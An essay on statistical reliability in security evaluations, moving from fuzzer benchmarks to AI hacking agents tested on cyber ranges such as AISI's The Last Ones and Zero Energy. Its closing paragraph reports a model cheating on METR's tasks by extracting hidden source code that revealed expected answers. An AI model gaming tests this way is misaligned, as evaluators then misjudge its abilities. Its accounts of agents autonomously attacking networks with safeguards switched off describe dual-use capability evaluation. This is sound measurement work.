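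*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) described LAVA-M's bugs as "solved" by modern fuzzers and unlike real vulnerabilities. Yet 26 of the 150 papers in the 2024 review used LAVA-M, while 15 used FuzzBench and six used Magma, partly because those two benchmarks came out only in 2020. Some of the later papers used LAVA-M only to allow comparison with older results, a practice that can keep a bad benchmark in use.

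### Magma and FuzzBench

Magma uses real bugs in real programs. To build it, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (*The Impact of Magma*, 2026) take bugs that developers have fixed, put the faulty code back into recent versions of the programs, and add a small check, called a canary, just before each fault. The canary records whether an input has "reached" the bug or "triggered" it.

Suppose a program has room for 100 bytes but copies however many the input file specifies. Any input that gets to the copying step reaches the bug, but only one that specifies more than 100 bytes triggers it. Even then, the fuzzer may not detect the bug if the program keeps running, so Magma counts detection separately.

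The canaries identify each bug directly, so nobody has to guess which crashes are duplicates. They also show how much harder it is to trigger a bug than to reach it. In a 24-hour test on the latest version of Magma, three fuzzers together reached 77 of the 127 bugs but triggered only 43.

Magma needs regular maintenance. When Hazimeh and colleagues updated it in 2025, 57 of its 138 bugs no longer fitted the current versions of the programs. They repaired most and retired 11. Magma contains only bugs that somebody has already found, which may favor fuzzers similar to the tools that found them. Because the list is public, researchers could tune their fuzzers to Magma too, though a varied set of real bugs is harder to exploit than LAVA-M's single pattern.

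FuzzBench is a Google service that runs researchers' fuzzers for free on a set of real programs, normally 20 times for 23 hours each. It mainly compares code coverage, but it can also count bugs after the runs have finished. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) counted bugs this way. The fuzzers it tested produced 341,595 bug reports, which software sorted into 409 groups and two engineers then reduced to 235 distinct bugs. This method avoids deciding in advance which bugs matter, but it takes a lot of work, and no fuzzer found a bug in seven of the 24 programs.

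### Why coverage and bug counts disagree

Böhme and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 (on a scale from −1 to 1) between how much code fuzzers covered and how many bugs they found. But when they ranked ten fuzzers once by coverage and once by bugs found, the agreement between the two rankings was only about 0.50.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The correlation uses measurements from throughout the runs, and both coverage and bug counts rise as a run goes on. Suppose fuzzer A covers 1,000 branches after one hour and 1,800 after 23 hours, while its bug count rises from one to four. Over the same period, fuzzer B's coverage rises from 900 branches to 1,700, and its bug count rises from two to six. Coverage and bug count rise together for both fuzzers, but B ends with more bugs than A despite covering less code.

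Coverage also weights every branch equally, although most branches contain no bugs. And a fuzzer can run the faulty code many times without triggering the bug, as Magma's canaries show.

Coverage can also be hard to measure. FishFuzz, another of the fuzzers that Schloegel and colleagues examined, adds extra checks to the program under test. The FishFuzz paper counted these checks as part of the program's code, and only FishFuzz had kept the inputs that reached them. On one program, FishFuzz's lead over another fuzzer was 8.44% by this count but only 1.69% with a neutral measurement.

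FuzzBench is meant to provide such neutral measurements. But Holl, Weiß and Borgolte (2026), in *The Things That Count*, found possible errors at every stage of FuzzBench's coverage analysis. For example, some fuzzers store notes and settings in the same folder as their test inputs, and FuzzBench then measures the coverage of files the fuzzer never ran. Holl and colleagues have proposed experiments to find out whether these errors change any rankings.

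### Does a bug ranking agree with itself?

The usual explanation for the disagreement is that coverage is an imperfect substitute for finding bugs, which is what matters. In *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) suspected that bug counts might be less reliable than coverage. They used split-half reliability, a method psychologists use to check whether the two halves of a questionnaire give similar results for the same people. Here, the programs are the questions and the fuzzers are the people answering them.

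The method works as follows:

1. Divide the benchmark programs at random into two equal halves.
2. Rank the fuzzers on each program by their average result over 20 runs.
3. Average each fuzzer's ranks within each half to get one overall ranking per half.
4. Calculate how well the two rankings agree.
5. Repeat with many other random divisions and take the average.

For n fuzzers with no ties, the agreement is

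1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones score about 0 and exactly opposite ones score −1. Suppose five fuzzers rank like this:

| Fuzzer | Rank on one half | Rank on the other half | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the agreement is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Now suppose another random division puts the programs on which A does well into the same half, and the squared differences add up to 22, so the agreement is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. If these were the only two divisions, the split-half reliability would be their average agreement, 0.35.

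Madadi and colleagues applied this to existing data on nine fuzzers from FuzzBench and to new runs of eight fuzzers on Magma, using up to 10,000 divisions for each. The runs took more than 100,000 CPU hours in total. The team also ranked the fuzzers by coverage on one half and by bugs on the other.

| Measures on the two halves | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
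| Bugs and bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage and bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, fuzzers' coverage on one set of programs predicts which will find the most bugs in a new set better than their bug counts do. On Magma, the two predict about equally well. Magma's bug rankings are probably more consistent because Magma contains many known bugs, whereas bugs in FuzzBench are sparse.

These numbers somewhat understate the benchmarks' reliability, since each half contains only eight or nine programs. A standard correction, 2r/(1 + r), estimates the reliability of the full set from the split-half value r. It raises the figures for bugs from 0.37 to about 0.54 on FuzzBench and from 0.60 to about 0.75 on Magma, though neither corrected figure is great.

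A ranking can be consistent without being correct. Ranking fuzzers alphabetically, for example, would give a perfect split-half reliability of 1. The bottom row of the table largely addresses this concern, because coverage predicts bugs in other programs and there is no reason to expect an alphabetical ranking to do so. Coverage predicts them only moderately well, though, so the results support reporting coverage alongside bug counts rather than instead of them.

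More runs would probably not make the bug rankings reliable. Madadi and colleagues had already averaged 20 runs per program, and they attribute the low FuzzBench figure mainly to fuzzers that do well on some programs and badly on others. In Miller's terms, this is variation between tasks, and only adding tasks reduces its effect. When each "half" was a single program, the agreement between bug rankings on FuzzBench was 0.07, so the best fuzzer on one program was close to a random pick on another.

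### Why a fixed seed is not enough

Many fuzzers let the user reuse the same random seed in every run, which seems a natural way to remove chance differences between runs. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the French research institute EURECOM, tested whether this makes runs repeatable.

They began with a modified fuzzer that never ran the target program, so any differences between runs had to come from the computer itself. Over 100 runs on their own server, the number of inputs processed in 23 hours ranged from 536 million to 587 million. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 1.8% on that server and 3.6% on Google's cloud. Small differences in temperature, memory access and the scheduling of other work can cause this much variation.

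The differences were much larger with real programs. Even with a fixed seed and a simple rule for choosing the next input, runs on the database program SQLite processed from 47 million to 640 million inputs. Across 20 programs, Zhang and colleagues could not show that fixing the seed made the runs less variable.

Fuzzing runs can diverge because fuzzers react to what happens during a run. Fuzzers descended from AFL normally prioritize inputs that run quickly, so a tiny delay can change which input comes next and every choice after that. The program under test can also behave inconsistently. When Zhang and colleagues fuzzed Bloaty, a tool for analyzing program files, one request to the operating system occasionally failed. The same input then followed a slightly different path through the code, so the fuzzer kept it in some runs and discarded it in others. The runs began to diverge within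 seconds, although the fuzzer had rated Bloaty as perfectly stable.

Even if a fixed seed did make every run identical, researchers would still need to try other seeds to learn how the fuzzer usually performs, because the result from one seed could be unusually good or bad.

### How many runs would be enough

The ranking of fuzzers on a single program can change from one experiment to the next, even with 20 runs per fuzzer. Zhang and colleagues found nine old FuzzBench experiments that had compared the same versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs, normally running each fuzzer 20 times per program. The ranking by median coverage was the same in all nine experiments for only one program. In one extreme case, a fuzzer came second in one experiment and ninth in another.

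This is compatible with the high reliability of coverage rankings in the study by Madadi and colleagues, because they averaged over eight or nine programs, while Zhang and colleagues looked at one program at a time, where many fuzzers are practically tied. On the download tool curl, for example, the popular fuzzers AFL++ and Honggfuzz swapped places within four days. Their average coverage over all nine experiments was 17,960 and 17,965, so it would be a mistake to declare either of them the winner.

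To plan an experiment, Zhang and colleagues calculate the number of runs from the size of the improvement (P) and the coefficient of variation (CV):

runs per fuzzer ≈ 1.8 / (Φ(P / (√2 × CV)) − 0.5)²

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This is essentially the earlier planning formula, with Φ used to estimate the A12 that a given improvement would produce. The constant is 1.8 instead of 1.3 mainly because the target power is 95% instead of 80%.

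If the coefficient of variation is 10%, detecting a 10% improvement takes about 27 runs of each fuzzer, a 5% improvement takes about 95, and a 2% improvement takes about 570. DARWIN's lead over AFL was 1.73%. Detecting a lead of that size would take about 190 runs of each fuzzer on a program with a coefficient of variation of 5%, which is fairly typical for coverage on the cloud.

Some pairs of fuzzers perform so similarly that the runs needed to tell them apart aren't worthwhile. On the encryption library Mbed TLS, separating FairFuzz from MOpt by coverage would take more than 21,000 runs of each. A difference that hard to detect would hardly matter to a user, so a paper can simply report that the two fuzzers performed about equally well on that program.

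### What a written guideline achieved

The audit probably helped make statistical tests and longer runs more common, although the field might have improved somewhat without it. FuzzBench helped too, because anyone who used it got 20 runs of nearly 24 hours without extra effort. But only 10% of the papers in the 2024 review used FuzzBench, so it can't explain most of the change.

Guidelines worked less well where researchers could follow the wording and miss the purpose. For example, a Mann-Whitney test with three runs per fuzzer looks rigorous but is pointless. The badges that some conferences award after reviewers examine a paper's software can also be mistaken for evidence that the results are correct. MemLock, FuzzJIT and FishFuzz all had badges for functional or reusable software, which are useful but don't validate the results. Two conferences also offer to reproduce a paper's results,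 and only 16 of 57 eligible papers passed that stricter check.

The guidelines also did not settle what researchers should measure. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, still call coverage and bug counts "ad hoc" and propose a new measure, the share of all inputs that trigger a bug. But this measure doesn't distinguish a thousand inputs that trigger the same bug from a thousand that each trigger a different one, which is much the same problem the audit found with counting crashes.

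Shared benchmarks can enforce good habits better than written advice, but only while someone maintains them. By 2025, Zhang and colleagues could no longer get reliable coverage reports from FuzzBench's online service and had to use data from 2021.

Other researchers found the errors in DARWIN and MemLock by running the fuzzers again, which they could do only because the code had been published. About three-quarters of the 289 papers also published their code. The published code for SoFi, another of the eight fuzzers, lacked crucial parts, so Schloegel and colleagues could check the bugs it had reported but could not test the fuzzer itself.

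## One hundred attacks per model on the same target

Research on AI hacking agents took off in 2023, five years after the fuzzing audit, but most experiments have been small. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed 19 papers describing 18 agents for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The papers didn't report the number of runs for four of the agents. The other 14 had between one and ten runs per model, averaging 4.6, and eight of them had exactly five.

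Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs, but they took this figure from the average number researchers use, not from what five runs can detect. With five runs of each agent on one task, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the successes split 5–0, 5–1 or 4–0.

Common scoring methods also hide some of the variation. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) found that 11 of 19 benchmarks mainly report either pass/fail results or pass@k. If testers run a task five times and report only pass@5, one success counts the same as five.

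More runs would not fix every problem. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 papers on language models and security for nine pitfalls, including test data that the model may have seen in training, inputs too long for the model to read in full, and failure to identify the exact version of the model. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and those papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases.

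A paper with a pitfall isn't necessarily wrong, though this result sounds as bad as the audit of 32 fuzzing papers. Evertz and colleagues also had labels for pitfalls that affected only part of a paper or were only likely to be present. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid when a company keeps its model's training data secret. But pitfalls can change results a lot. In one experiment, leaking 20% of the test data into a model's training raised its score by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

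### Four hundred runs

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same server. The server had three deliberate weaknesses: a flawed web shop, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server open to anyone. An agent had up to 25 turns per run, and a run was a full success if the agent exploited all three. The prompt described the attack as an authorized test and listed its stages in order. The scaffold also prompted agents to move on when they kept repeating themselves.

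| Model | No weaknesses exploited | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 |

These numbers are useful because hardly anyone else has repeated the same attack so many times. They are no guide to what AI can do now, because the models are old and the target was easy.

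He and colleagues cite the spread from 25% to 85% as evidence that single runs are unreliable, but that spread is between the averages of different models over 100 runs each. Each row of the table shows how much one model varied between runs. Qwen, for example, exploited anywhere from none to all three of the weaknesses under the same conditions, and GPT-4o-mini went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences.

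The ranking also depends on what counts as success. Gemini exploited all three weaknesses far more often than GPT-4o-mini, but it exploited none in eight of its runs. GPT-4o-mini exploited at least one in every run, so it was slightly more dependable for an attacker who needs only one.

### What fewer runs would have shown

Suppose the true rates of full success are 85% for Gemini and 56% for GPT-4o-mini, and a researcher runs each model once. There are four possible results:

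- Only Gemini succeeds: 0.85 × 0.44 = 37%
- Both succeed: 0.85 × 0.56 = 48%
- Both fail: 0.15 × 0.44 = 7%
- Only GPT-4o-mini succeeds: 0.15 × 0.56 = 8%

The better model comes out ahead only 37% of the time. The most likely result is a tie, at 54%, even though the true gap is 29 percentage points.

With five runs each, Gemini would have more successes 76% of the time, and the models would tie 16% of the time. GPT-4o-mini would still come out ahead about 8% of the time, because the extra runs mostly break ties. So the better model would usually come out ahead after five runs, but the difference would be statistically significant only about 6% of the time.

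A hundred runs per model are enough to establish a difference between the models. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 17 to 40 points, and the p-value is below 0.0001.

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs per model and target, and closer to 100 for detecting medium-sized differences. Thirty is a reasonable minimum, but at these success rates it would still miss the difference between Gemini and GPT-4o-mini about a third of the time. (Ten attempts, the number AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, equals the highest number in Happe and Cito's review.)

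All 400 runs used the same three weaknesses, however, so the models might well rank differently on another server.

### Unequal settings

Erdem meant to run every model at a temperature of 0.3, but the scaffold left this setting out of its requests to Claude, which therefore ran at the default of 1.0. Erdem discovered this only by checking the code afterwards. A higher temperature makes runs more varied, so Erdem does not compare the variety of Claude's attacks with that of the other models, but still compares success rates, arguing that temperature wouldn't consistently raise or lower them. That may be true, but the experiment can't confirm it, because no model ran at two temperatures.

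The models also differed in how much of the conversation they kept. The three commercial models kept only their initial instructions and the last ten messages, about five turns, while Qwen, which ran locally, kept the whole conversation.

In 57% of its runs, qwen found login details on the file server and tried them on the remote login, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, and Claude and Gemini never did. Erdem's abstract links this behavior to the models that kept the most conversation history, but GPT-4o-mini kept as little as Claude and Gemini.

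The order of the attack is probably a better explanation. Claude and Gemini usually followed the order in the prompt, which put the file server last, so they attacked the remote login before they could find the details. The zeros therefore don't show that these models couldn't reuse a password.

The turn limit was the same for every model, but it affected some more than others. GPT-4o-mini reached it in 23 of its failed runs, and Gemini in seven. If all of those runs had succeeded with more turns, GPT-4o-mini's success rate would have risen from 56% to 79% and Gemini's from 85% to 92%, narrowing the gap between them from 29 percentage points to 13. Both rates are upper limits, since some of those runs might still have failed.

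### Outages recorded as refusals

The most serious problem came from Anthropic's servers, which were overloaded on the night Erdem tested Claude. Of 1,135 requests, 91 returned an error. The scaffold didn't retry them and labeled them "refused", the same label it used when a model declined to continue for safety reasons. If an error occurred in the first two turns, the scaffold prompted Claude again, but any later error ended the run. Errors occurred in 42 runs, and 39 of those ended without full success.

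Erdem's first draft therefore reported that Claude refused at random in 42% of its 100 runs, with a reasonably narrow 95% confidence interval of 33% to 52%. This would have been an important finding about safety training. But when Erdem read the logs, all 91 "refusals" contained the same error message and had arrived in about half a second, while Claude's real answers took two to five seconds.

Erdem found no real refusals in any of the 400 runs. However, the prompt described the attack as authorized, and Erdem tried no other wording, so the experiment doesn't show how often these models would refuse a more suspicious request.

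The corrected paper still gives Claude's success rate as 61%, which counts the 39 interrupted runs as failures. Without them, Claude succeeded in all 61 remaining runs. This is a little too generous, because it drops the runs that hit an error and failed but keeps three that hit an error and still succeeded. Without any of the 42 affected runs, Claude succeeded in all 58 that remain, with a 95% confidence interval of 94% to 100%.

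Counting the runs interrupted by outages as failures biases the 61% figure downward. Erdem argues that the outages don't bias the figure because they had nothing to do with Claude's behavior, but that is a reason to leave those runs out.

The choice reverses the ranking, much as the time limit did for AFL and AFLFast. If interrupted runs count as failures, Gemini beats Claude by 85% to 61% (p = 0.0002). If all the affected runs are left out, Claude beats Gemini by 100% to 85% (p ≈ 0.001). The second result is a stronger comparison of ability, although the models still ran at different temperatures and on separate copies of the server.

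Excluding interrupted runs can also introduce bias. Longer runs make more requests, so they are more likely to hit an outage. If an agent takes longer when it is struggling, the interrupted runs would probably have failed more often than the rest, and excluding them inflates the success rate. This probably matters little here, because 32 of the 39 interrupted runs averaged only about three turns, while Claude's successful runs averaged 16.

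The best solution is to repeat the interrupted runs, using a definition of "interrupted" that the testers chose before seeing the results. Erdem plans to repeat Claude's runs with automatic retries. If testers can't repeat the runs, they can report the success rate with and without them. The 61% figure describes how often this scaffold worked that night, but it is a poor estimate of the threat because an attacker could try again later.

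Checking the results over time also helps catch such problems. Claude's success rate on the web shop fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50, while the other models showed no significant trend.

### A large effect from three runs

Erdem could run each model 100 times partly because the target was so simple. Larger targets take more time and money, and Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Controlled to the Wild* that researchers will often have to make do with a few runs. Their protocol, EthiBench, therefore emphasizes effect size. They work at Ethiack, a security company with a stake in such comparisons. According to Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One*, the company also tests its own agent, Hackian, with the protocol.

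Conde and colleagues tested agents on three web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities, running each set-up three times. A language model compared the agents' reports with the list of known vulnerabilities, and a matching algorithm made sure that each vulnerability counted only once. The main score, F1, combines recall (the share of known vulnerabilities that the agent found) with precision (the share of its reports that were correct):

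F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two of the agents, PentAGI and Strix, used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. PentAGI's average F1 was 12.35 percentage points higher than Strix's, with a p-value of 0.0577, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Conde and colleagues also calculated Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical standard deviation within each group. It was 2.168, and by convention anything above 0.8 is large.

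They conclude that dismissing the lead as noise would be a mistake. They are right about the p-value, since three runs give little statistical power. A company that has to choose an agent today also can't wait for certainty, and if it cares about F1, PentAGI is the better bet.

But with so few runs, the effect size is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for d extends from just below zero to about 4.3. In F1, PentAGI could be anywhere from about one point worse than Strix to 25 points better. Small samples also tend to exaggerate d, and the standard correction reduces it from 2.17 to 1.73.

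Nor does d provide separate evidence that the lead is real. With n runs of each agent, the t-test uses the statistic

t = d × √(n/2)

which is 2.168 × √1.5, or about 2.66. The p-value follows almost directly from this number, so a large d and a borderline p-value are two descriptions of the same data. With three runs each, d has to be above about 2.27 to reach significance.

The convention that a d of 0.8 is large is especially misleading here. If two agents were equally good and their scores followed a bell curve, three runs of each would produce a d above 0.8 in either direction about 38% of the time.

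Cohen's d also doesn't measure practical importance, although Conde and colleagues suggest it does. If each agent's score barely varied between runs, a one-point lead could produce a d of 2. The 12-point difference and its confidence interval are more useful to someone choosing an agent.

This comparison was also one of 24, covering four scores for each pair among the four best set-ups. Eight of the p-values were below 0.05, but the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely some are to look significant by chance. Erdem adjusted for this across 37 tests with the Holm-Bonferroni method. For these 24, the method would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/24, or about 0.002, but it was 0.0043, so none would pass. The method is rather strict here because the four scores overlap, but it still makes a single p-value of 0.0577 look weaker as evidence.

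More runs wouldn't settle which score to use. PentAGI's recall was 17 points higher than Strix's, but its precision was 26 points lower. Its lead disappears on F0.5, which gives more weight to precision (−0.29 points, p = 0.96). Whether PentAGI is better therefore depends on how much time the user can spend sorting through false reports.

It also depends on how often the user plans to run the agent. When Conde and colleagues combined the findings from all three runs, Strix's recall nearly doubled and its reports remained fairly precise. PentAGI also found more vulnerabilities, but its false reports accumulated, and on two of the three applications its combined F1 was lower than its average for a single run.

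Running each agent a few more times would be a better way to find out whether PentAGI's lead in F1 is real than arguing about p-values and effect sizes. Five runs of each would give more than 80% power if the true d is 2.17, but the testers would need about 26 if it is only 0.8. They should choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the p-value falls below 0.05 makes a false positive more likely.

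## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges and time horizons

Some of the most widely reported AI hacking results of 2026 come from AISI's cyber ranges, and they too are based on about ten runs per model. AISI has built only a few ranges, so it also tests models on a larger suite of short tasks. It converts those results into a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate.

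### Three completions against six

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, has 32 steps and requires about 20 hours of expert work. It covers four subnetworks and about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The agent starts with access to the network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

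In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. That checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The counts of 3 and 6 match the earlier example of agents A and B, so the exact 95% intervals are again 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. For 3 of 10, the lower end (about 7%) is the success rate at which three or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end (about 65%) is the rate at which three or fewer successes would have that probability.

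Fisher's test compares the two checkpoints directly. Together they had nine successes in 20 runs. If the checkpoints were equally good, each of the 167,960 possible sets of nine runs would be equally likely to be the successful ones. In 62,120 of these sets, one checkpoint has at least six of the nine successes. The p-value is therefore 62,120/167,960, or 0.37, the same as in the earlier example.

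AISI describes the newer checkpoint's results as stronger and concludes that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates. That may well be right, but the results on The Last Ones are weak evidence for it. The 95% interval for the difference between the two checkpoints runs from −12 to +60 percentage points by Newcombe's method, a common way to compare two proportions.

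Equal counts are no more informative. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint both succeeded three times, but the interval for the difference between them is about −36 to +36 points. (gentic.news gives GPT-5.5's count as 2 of 10, which would hardly change anything, since the interval for its success rate would then be 3% to 56%.)

The claim that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range is better supported, because a single success proves that a model can do it. This doesn't show that Mythos Preview completes the range more often than other models. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, completed the range in none of its ten runs, and the difference between Mythos Preview's three completions and none has a p-value of 0.21.

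As with agents A and B, distinguishing true rates of 30% and 60% with 80% power would take at least 42 runs of each model. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a range costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, so all 84 runs would cost about $7,000. That doesn't seem prohibitive for a result that governments and companies use to judge how urgently to act.

### What the number of steps adds

AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, because a count of full completions doesn't measure partial progress. The first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

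If each of Mythos Preview's three full completions counts as 32 steps, its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average. Most of the difference between the two models' averages therefore comes from three runs. Perhaps both models tended to get stuck around the middle of the attack and Mythos Preview sometimes got past the obstacle, but the averages alone don't show where each run stopped.

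Like code coverage in fuzzing, the average number of steps completed can reveal differences that a handful of full successes would miss. But the 32 steps aren't equally difficult, and they aren't independent tests. An agent that can't get past step 18 never tries most of the later steps, some of which it might find easy.

The first Mythos checkpoint failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI had a similar problem interpreting the results of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a record can't show whether a model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

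### Why the shaded band is not a confidence interval

AISI's graphs plot each model's average number of steps against the tokens it has used. A shaded band around each line shows the range from the worst run to the best. The captions describe the band correctly, but readers used to error bars could easily mistake it for a 95% confidence interval for the average.

The two behave in opposite ways as the number of runs grows. A larger sample has more chances to include an unusually good or bad run, so the band tends to widen. The confidence interval narrows, because more runs give a better estimate of the average. For results that follow a bell curve, the typical widths are as follows, in standard deviations:

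| Runs | From worst run to best | 95% confidence interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

This matters for the April graph because the number of runs changes partway along some of the lines. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, but only five up to 100 million. Beyond 10 million tokens, their bands will tend to narrow even though the averages become less certain. The averages can also jump at that point because they cover different runs. AISI marks the change with a dashed line.

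The band does happen to be a valid confidence interval for the true median, which lies outside it only if every run lands on the same side of the median. With ten runs, the probability of that is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, so the band covers the median about 99.8% of the time. With five runs, the figure is about 94%. Hardly anyone would read the graph this way, and because the band's confidence level depends on the number of runs, it is a poor way to compare models.

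AISI could plot the individual runs to show how much a model's results vary, and add a confidence interval for the average.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented a much harder range, Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route through the network that its designers planted for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit an unintended path in a company network whose design has been through a security review.

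OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its completed runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The completed runs exclude a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI was right not to count it as a failure, since counting such runs as failures distorted Claude's success rate in Erdem's experiment. With only one such run, the choice makes a modest difference. Counting it as a failure would reduce the lower end of the 95% interval from 72% (11 of 11) to 62% (11 of 12).

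For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 of 12, the lower end is the success rate p at which 12 successes in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

p¹² = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

A perfect score in 12 runs therefore doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. A model that failed one time in four would still have about a 3% chance of succeeding in all 12.

The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, on the other hand, is far too large to be luck. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.002. A dozen runs are plenty when one model always succeeds and another always fails. (AISI does note that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.)

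Both Astra models have a 100% success rate, but they differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Comparing time and cost is a sensible way to keep getting information from a test that the best models always pass.

Constantin's headline figure of five hours is less useful. It comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. The fastest time also tends to fall as the number of runs increases, so the fastest of 12 runs isn't comparable with the fastest of three. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI needed to build the range, but Thesis9 points out that passing a test and writing one are different tasks.

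### A head start in every run

Zero Energy also had a configuration error. The models were supposed to break into an outward-facing machine before they could reach the protected part of the network. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, citing AISI's technical report, that the error let them reach internal systems without this step. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold.

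This is a systematic error, and no number of repetitions would remove it. A full attack from outside has two parts:

P(full attack) = P(getting in) × P(taking control once inside)

The 12 successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra's probability of completing the attack once inside was probably at least 74%. They provide almost no evidence about its probability of getting in. If the model could get in only 20% of the time, the full attack would succeed at most 20% of the time, even though the success rate in the test was 100%.

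The result is still good evidence on a slightly different question, which is how well a model attacks once it has a foothold. Attackers often have one, and The Last Ones also starts from one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which is better than trying to correct the old figure afterwards.

Other features of the test also affected every run. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user of the public version could do. Zero Energy had automatic defenses but no human or AI security staff to notice and respond to an attack. AISI also had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

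The lack of internet access may have held the models back, and AISI thinks that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their performance. It therefore calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of what the models can do on this network, but the results don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies. A monitored network could be harder to attack, and a large, untidy one could be easier or harder.

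### How to calculate a cyber time horizon

AISI uses its suite of short tasks to track progress. In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI reports the results as a time horizon, measured in hours of human work, which is easier to interpret than a percentage score on an unfamiliar test.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Give every task an expert time. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
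2. Run the model on every task, normally five times, with at most 2.5 million tokens per run.
3. Fit a curve that shows how the success rate falls as the expert time rises.
4. Find the expert time at which the curve crosses 80%.

The usual choice for the third step is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% toward zero. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, an independent study, uses such curves and takes its method from METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons for software tasks. One way to write the curve is

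success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the expert time, h is the time at which the model succeeds half the time, and b controls how steeply the curve falls. Suppose h is 64 minutes and b is 1. The success rate for a 16-minute task is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, so the model's 80% time horizon is 16 minutes. For a four-hour task, the success rate is about 21%.

AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also 16 minutes. This means that the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model has the same token limit.

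The choice of an 80% success rate greatly affects the time horizon. In the example, the 50% horizon is four times as long as the 80% horizon. With a flatter curve (b = 0.5), it would be 16 times as long. Time horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate.

The second step also requires deciding what counts as success. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

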